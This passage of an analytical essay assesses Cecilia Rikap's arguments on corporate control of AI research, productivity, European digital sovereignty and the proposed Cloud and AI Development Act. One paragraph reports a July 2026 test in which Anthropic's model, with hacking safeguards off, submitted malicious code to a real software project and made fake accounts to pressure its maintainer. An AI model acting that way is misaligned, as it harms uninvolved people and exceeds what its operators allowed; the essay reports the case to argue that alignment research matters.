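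The median company-funded paper received 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. But the correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. They also found that company-funded papers cited one another more than average, though the other two groups showed this tendency even more strongly.

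Companies are much more prominent among the most influential papers. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined top-cited papers from leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly 80 per cent of those from 2018–19 had a corporate author or funder, according to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* This fits Rikap's view that a few set the agenda, but it doesn't show whether the companies changed what others studied or hired people who would have written the influential papers anyway.

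Companies and universities collaborate less than Rikap's account might suggest. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. Universities still produced the most. Academics and company researchers wrote together significantly less often than they would have if authors had paired up at random. Random pairing is a demanding standard, because people tend to write with colleagues at their own institution, but the result suggests that much academic AI research is done without a corporate partner.

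The evidence for Microsoft's role as a link to China is stronger. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts papers from leading conferences and lists 612 for Microsoft Research Asia, 407 for the rest of Microsoft's research staff, 544 for Alibaba, 57 for Google and 21 for Amazon. Google's number is so low that the count may have missed papers by staff who listed their employer as DeepMind or Google Brain. Rikap combined those names when she counted Google's NeurIPS papers.

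The companies may be less visible at conferences because they need conferences less now. Gnewuch and Ruas think industry is moving to its own channels, and cite the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4, which the companies released without peer review. OpenAI did not reveal GPT-4's size or training data. By 2024, industry was producing 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to figures in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

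These later developments support Rikap's broad conclusion better than her conference study does. A small number of companies decide what the most capable AI systems are like, and outsiders often can't see much of how they do it. But "industry" includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were marginal or did not exist during most of the period she studied. Whether their decisions count as those of the three cloud companies depends on the contracts and investments between the labs and the cloud companies, which a network of conference papers doesn't show.

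### Rikap on AI risk

Rikap thinks much of the public debate about AI is misdirected. She told the Green European Journal that people marvel at what AI agents can do and conclude that the technology is wonderful or horrible, but "extremely powerful either way". They then stop asking who develops it and for what purposes. She also thinks the attention paid to Elon Musk and other far-right technology bosses distracts people from the roots of corporate power.

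She applied this to regulation in her Common Wealth report. She argued that technology executives' calls for rules on how people use AI drew attention away from who writes it and who profits. "Regulating the technology is not regulating its monopolisation," she wrote. She granted that the European Union's AI Act at least holds large companies accountable for how their technology is used. But those companies can more easily afford to comply than smaller developers, and neither the Act nor the American executive order of the time made them publish their training data.

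Rikap says little in these works about catastrophic risk, superintelligence or alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* (Rikap, 2025) opens with a list of harms that includes disinformation, overconsumption, the disciplining of workers and the use of AI in military decisions. These are all things that organisations do with AI, and the list doesn't include AI systems acting against the wishes of the people running them.

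A test in July 2026 produced evidence of that danger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

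Public ownership would not have made this model safe. If a public research agency of the kind Rikap proposes trained a comparable system, it would face the same problem and need the alignment research that her account passes over. Rikap could fairly answer that ownership affects how fast developers go and how much they let outsiders check. That is a good reason to worry about monopoly as well as dangerous behaviour, but not a reason to dismiss dangerous behaviour as a distraction.

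Her point about who sets the agenda applies to safety research. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, companies concentrate on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems like bias that appear once people use a model. This focus could leave important harms understudied, but it is no reason to think the risks companies do study are imaginary.

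### Work and productivity

Rikap expects AI built for profit to replace workers wherever that is cheaper, and she expects employers to use the threat of replacement to control those who remain. In her 2025 brief, she also mentions algorithmic management, in which software allocates and monitors work. She is especially concerned about creative jobs. In her slides, she cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that three-quarters of generative AI's value will come from research, software engineering, marketing and customer service. She also predicts there that creative workers will become fact-checkers of machine output.

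Rikap also calls the promised productivity gains exaggerated. In the brief, she writes that AI should raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over the next decade, a figure from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The figure is for total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It is the total for the United States over ten years, or about 0.05 per cent a year. The effect on GDP would be somewhat larger, because firms would also invest more.

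Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he said he expected AI to have a meaningful impact on about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, with an average gain of about 14 per cent, which gives roughly 0.66 per cent. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent because some tasks would be harder for AI to learn, as they depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

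The result depends on those two inputs, and both now look too low. The savings estimate came from early experiments with customer-service staff and writers. Acemoglu also assumed that AI would not transform scientific research within the decade, and dismissed language models that write Shakespearean sonnets as "gimmicks". By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If AI could profitably take on 20 per cent of tasks and save 30 per cent of their cost, the result would be 6 per cent, about eleven times the number Rikap cites.

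However, firms do not automatically benefit from everything a model can do. Rikap cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had almost no effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers and created new tasks in some jobs. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone, but the findings are still a warning that employers can adopt a tool widely without getting much more out of their staff.

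There is some tension between Rikap's two predictions. AI can replace many people and add little to productivity if it is only slightly cheaper than they were, because employers then save little on each job and the economy produces hardly any more. But if AI becomes good enough to do most creative and technical work at a fraction of the cost, the 0.53 per cent estimate must be too low. Rikap also makes an argument that doesn't depend on that estimate. She says part of America's apparent productivity is value captured from the rest of the world, and that productivity figures ignore social and ecological costs. On that view, even if the gain were large, we would still need to ask who received it and who bore those costs.

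## Her plan for digital sovereignty, and the objections to it

Rikap defines digital sovereignty as states and their people having democratic control over technologies essential to their lives and self-government. European officials ask for less. The Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the EU's digital sovereignty as a capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Rikap would not call a bloc sovereign if it were independent in this sense but its citizens had no say over what its companies built.

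Storing data in Europe doesn't meet her definition either, because an American company may still decide what the software does and when to withdraw it. Buying from European firms also falls short, because Rikap thinks parts of the industry tend towards monopoly whatever the owner's nationality. She points to China, whose tech giants she considers as predatory as the American ones. She calls policies based only on where a technology comes from "techno-nationalism".

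Rikap cites the International Criminal Court as an example of the harm dependence can cause. She writes that Microsoft closed the court's account at the US government's request, completely paralysing its work. That overstates what happened. The court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, but Microsoft says it never suspended its services to the court itself. Her point still holds, because a US government decision cut off an official in The Hague from his email.

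### Lessons from Brazil

The plan goes back to *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, a white paper that Rikap wrote in December 2024 with Cédric Durand, Paolo Gerbaudo, Paris Marx and Edemilson Paraná. It was meant for governments anywhere. In September 2025 she adapted it to the EU in her brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), the think tank of Europe's social democrats.

In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to suspend accounts linked to the riot of 8 January 2023. Rikap coordinated an open letter in which economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Thomas Piketty, supported Brazil's right to set its own digital rules. X briefly got around the ban by changing its network provider. It switched back a day later, when the court set a fine of almost $1 million a day, and then began to comply. Rikap considers the court's action the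 boldest enforcement of the law against a large technology company so far, and recommends it to other authorities.

Rikap cites Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, as a warning. Most Brazilians adopted it, but it eventually became part of Google Wallet, and she concludes that a public service on its own risks being absorbed into a Big Tech ecosystem. She therefore advises both Brazil and Europe to build all the layers together. But Pix is a doubtful example, because the central bank still runs the system and sets its rules, and Google is one of many ways to reach it. Google may learn something about its users' payments, but it can't shut Pix down or charge others for using it.

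### How the public-led digital stack would work

Under Rikap's plan, for example, a hospital that wanted software to help doctors read X-rays would look in a public marketplace for computing services. A start-up might offer a program there, built on an open, publicly funded foundation model and run in a public data centre. A public research agency would keep the model up to date and ask hospitals what they needed next. The start-up could charge for its program, but nobody could restrict access to the underlying model.

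The plan depends on government demand. Rikap wants EU states to buy digital products and services only through the stack, so that it has customers from the beginning. She suggests that this could start with a single sector, such as healthcare or education. In the long run, she also wants search engines, online marketplaces and social media to be public utilities.

The research agency would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but would have enough social scientists and humanities scholars to influence which models it builds and what data it uses. Rikap argues that building a frontier model takes hundreds of scientists working together for years, which is hard to arrange through ordinary research grants.

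Rikap thinks Europe's existing projects leave out the marketplace. The EU's AI factories offer start-ups and researchers computing power on public supercomputers, so they don't have to rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But a start-up that trains a model there may still have to sell it through one of those companies. Gaia-X, a European project to connect many providers under common standards, is so decentralised that using it takes more skill than renting from one company. Rikap concedes that the big clouds are convenient, and wants a single public space that is equally convenient.

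Each public institution in the stack would have its own governing body, with trade unions, independent civil society groups, contributing governments and elected representatives of the research agency. The state would fund these bodies but could not direct them. Their members would leave at different times to preserve experience. Part of the funding would come from taxes on digital services or levies on the data that large platforms extract for free.

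Rikap would also give the state a "golden share" in the European affiliates of large digital companies. A golden share lets its owner outvote all other shareholders in certain circumstances, and she wants the state to use it to supervise new services and audit algorithms before release. This would probably be challenged in court, since the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly struck down golden shares that governments kept in privatised companies because they discouraged investment from other countries. A law could give regulators the same right to audit without making the state a shareholder.

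Institutions that receive European funds would have to refuse Big Tech's money and services for research. The aim is to stop the companies from steering public science. But "services" includes cloud computing, so a university could hardly comply until the public stack was working. If the EU imposed the rule before then, it would take computing power away from the researchers who are supposed to build the alternative.

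### Why not rely on competition?

Rikap's case for public provision rests on three premises: some layers of the stack tend towards a single provider, breaking up the companies would not change this, and a public service can be democratic and good enough to use.

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Foundation models seem to fit, because they are very expensive to train and cost very little to copy. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete at the frontier, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind with models that anyone can download. Rikap could reply that natural monopoly is about costs, and that several companies paying to train similar models is the waste she has in mind.

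She also makes a stronger claim, that AI services improve with use until private challengers have almost no chance. This fits search, where Google held off its rivals for decades, but not foundation models, where Anthropic caught up even though ChatGPT had far more users than Claude for years. In the cloud, economies of scale have left three large companies, which is a serious concentration but not a monopoly.

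The premise that accumulated data makes private challengers hopeless is also a problem for Rikap's own plan, because a public challenger would start with the same handicap. She says the public stack would offer an alternative to Big Tech without fully replacing it, so Europe would pay for another set of data centres and models. She would help the public stack by guaranteeing it customers and requiring large companies to share data they extract in Europe. These measures might work, but they could also help a private challenger.

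Rikap argues that companies separated by a break-up could keep exchanging data and research, and so remain one system in practice. Her examples are Microsoft and OpenAI, which shared what they needed to develop ChatGPT, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group, which still cross-reference their data. These examples show that legal separation is not enough by itself, but no court had split up either pair and forbidden them to share data. They are a good reason to add rules on data to a break-up, which would be a much smaller step than creating a public stack.

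The EU already has such rules for some services. Its Digital Markets Act bars "gatekeepers", platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers, from using those businesses' private data to compete with them. This ban targets much the same danger that Rikap describes with her panopticon. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers, although neither met the act's usual size thresholds, and a third into whether the act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud.

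No cloud provider was a gatekeeper in June 2026, according to the memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law on data centres and public purchasing. The memorandum supports Rikap on one important point by describing the EU's existing rules on switching between clouds as useful but insufficient, because they do not create European services to switch to. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent.

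### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In response, the Commission would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels of sovereignty. Level 1 is mainly about keeping data in Europe, and companies assess themselves. From level 2 upwards, independent auditors check them. Governments would decide which activities matter to public order, such as policing or border control, and buy only audited services for those.

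Rikap attacked the proposal within weeks. Rikap and Stan (2026) argue in *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?* that even level 4 "leaves space for cloud giants" because the act restricts foreign control of a provider but not foreign ownership. On their reading, a European subsidiary could qualify if it were formally separate from its American parent and kept its data, staff and infrastructure in Europe.

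This is probably wrong for an ordinary subsidiary. The act borrows its definition of control from the regulation on the European Defence Fund, which defines it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through intermediaries. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary has that ability, wherever the subsidiary's directors live. Lawyers who have analysed the proposal read it this way too. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that level 3 requires EU ownership and control, with an exception for countries the Commission has approved, and that level 4 has no such exception. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* gives the same account of level 4. Auditors would also trace a provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners, as the legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery points out, so a subsidiary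 that is separate only in name would be unlikely to qualify.

Rikap and Stan have a better case if the American company holds only a minority stake, or none. For example, a French firm could run Microsoft's software under licence without any American shareholder. Level 4 is meant to address this by requiring the provider to keep effective control of all its software components, but it is hard to know how strictly auditors would apply this requirement to code written in the United States. It is odd for Rikap in particular to object to a test of control, because a test of ownership would miss every company that Big Tech controls without owning.

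Her criticism is much stronger at the lower levels. The Commission expects only about 10 per cent of public-sector uses to need the top two levels. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* estimates that around a fifth fall under level 2, and says an American provider might have to ring-fence its European operations to qualify. Zuzanna Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, estimate that about 70 per cent fall under level 1, and agree that American companies could still supply level 2. The three cloud companies could therefore keep competing for roughly nine-tenths of public uses. Warso and Irion conclude that the act will probably preserve the status quo. This is close to Rikap's verdict, though they interpret the upper levels differently.

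The proposal contains limited versions of her ideas. Public bodies could share their own data centres through a "EuroCloud Federation" and charge one another no more than cost. The Commission could buy cloud services on behalf of national governments. But membership of the federation is voluntary, and when governments compare bids, a bidder's contribution to European technology must be an "ancillary and not decisive" factor. Rikap wants public purchasing to go only through the public stack.

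She and Stan also suspect that Microsoft's lobbying influenced the Commission. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to appoint European directors for its European data centres, provide backup copies of its code for partners such as SAP and Orange, and challenge in court any order to suspend its services. They say these promises fit the later proposal "like hand in glove". But Microsoft may simply have seen what European governments were about to ask for, and the industry's reaction doesn't suggest that it wrote the proposal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, attacked the proposal the day it was published, in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026).

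Their most useful contribution is a count of public contracts. They found 3,609 agreements for AI or cloud services between EU member states and the three cloud companies, worth €10.8 billion. More than two-thirds were with Microsoft. Large Chinese companies had only 144. The biggest growth came in 2024 and 2025, when European politicians were already talking about sovereignty.

These figures come from a project that Rikap and Stan have yet to publish. They include memorandums of understanding, which may not commit anyone to spend money, and there is no total for public spending on cloud services to compare them with. The average agreement is worth about €3 million, which suggests that ministries and agencies made many separate decisions. A central rule could redirect those more easily than a few very large contracts.

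The act was still a proposal in early December 2026. Members of the European Parliament were working on it in November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the planned date for final adoption. The rules would apply a year after they enter into force, so public buyers are unlikely to have to follow them before late 2028.

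### Money and chips

Cost is the most obvious objection to Rikap's plan. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital investment that year, and Google's parent company Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Rikap accepts that a public stack would be expensive, but gives no figure. She proposes that many countries share the cost, which would also keep them from building the same thing several times.

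Rikap's example of a digital tax comes from the province of Buenos Aires, whose government was among the first to introduce one but collected only $14.5 million between 2021 and 2024. An EU-wide tax would raise far more, but the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies.

The public stack doesn't have to match Amazon's spending, because Amazon serves customers all over the world. Data centres for Europe's hospitals and schools would cost a small part of that. But training a frontier model costs the same whether ten hospitals use it or a thousand. Europe could probably afford the public data centres and marketplace that Rikap wants well before it could afford a research agency able to keep up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

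EuroStack, a rival programme led by the Italian digital-policy specialist Francesca Bria, does have a cost estimate. Bria and her colleagues put it at about €300 billion over ten years, less than Amazon and Alphabet together planned to spend in 2026 alone. Like Rikap's plan, EuroStack covers everything from chips to AI and relies on public purchasing, but it gives European companies a much larger role. Rikap cites it as one of several efforts with a similar purpose. Her warning about home-grown monopolies still applies to it, because a European company that won most of the contracts could gain the power Microsoft has now. Bria's answer is to connect many providers through open standards. EuroStack could start sooner than Rikap's plan, because European cloud companies already have data centres and customers, while the institutions Rikap proposes don't exist yet.

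Both plans need foreign chips. Rikap concedes that Europe has little chance of catching up with Nvidia in designing AI chips, or with Taiwan's TSMC in making them, at least in the short and medium term. She suggests that European institutions buy chips together. That might get them a better price, but it wouldn't help if the US restricted exports. The Commission's proposal avoids the problem by leaving hardware out of its sovereignty levels, though Warso and Irion want it included.

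The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation, argues that complete insulation from foreign suppliers is "not realistically available" for the cloud and AI services that matter most. ICLE is criticising the Commission's act, but its argument applies more strongly to Rikap, who would go further. It also expects the strictest levels to spread beyond the 10 per cent of public uses that the Commission has in mind, and perhaps into private business.

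Rikap can answer that she wants international cooperation and never asked for complete insulation. A public cloud that runs on American chips would still free its users from American control of their software and data. If relations with Washington broke down, chips already in European data centres would keep working, while a rented service could stop the same day. So partial sovereignty is worth something, though Europe would have to keep buying new chips to stay near the frontier.

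### Would people want to use it, and could they trust it?

Rikap's evidence that the public sector can do this comes mostly from good public services that are much simpler than a frontier AI model. Uruguay's state telecommunications company built the infrastructure that brings internet access to 94 per cent of households. Estonia's government exchanges data through X-Road, an open-source system. A closer comparison is Apertus, an open model that Swiss public universities released in 2025 with its training data documented. It showed that public institutions can train a large model in the open, but that they were well behind the best companies.

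Under her rule on exclusive purchasing, a hospital that must buy from the public stack can't leave if the software is poor, so the stack would lose the pressure to improve that she wants among the companies selling on top of it. The Commission's proposal lets public bodies depart from its rules if no reasonable alternative exists or the cost would be disproportionate. Rikap's plan needs a similar exception, at least in its first years.

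Her critics also worry that governments would use a public stack to watch their citizens. Rikap wants several countries to run the stack so that no single government can misuse or dismantle it. She also wants an international agreement against digital surveillance of citizens, and would let people opt out of schemes such as digital identity cards.

But she also wants a public agency to hold large platforms' data, government contractors to hand over the data they collect, and Europe to pool anonymised health records. She even suggests that the governing body use digital technology to "sense" what people want. Together, these powers would give public institutions their own panopticon. Whether they can be trusted with it depends on their independence, and a government could capture the stack by controlling appointments to the governing body. Rikap doesn't explain who would choose the civil society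 representatives or who could dismiss a board that failed.
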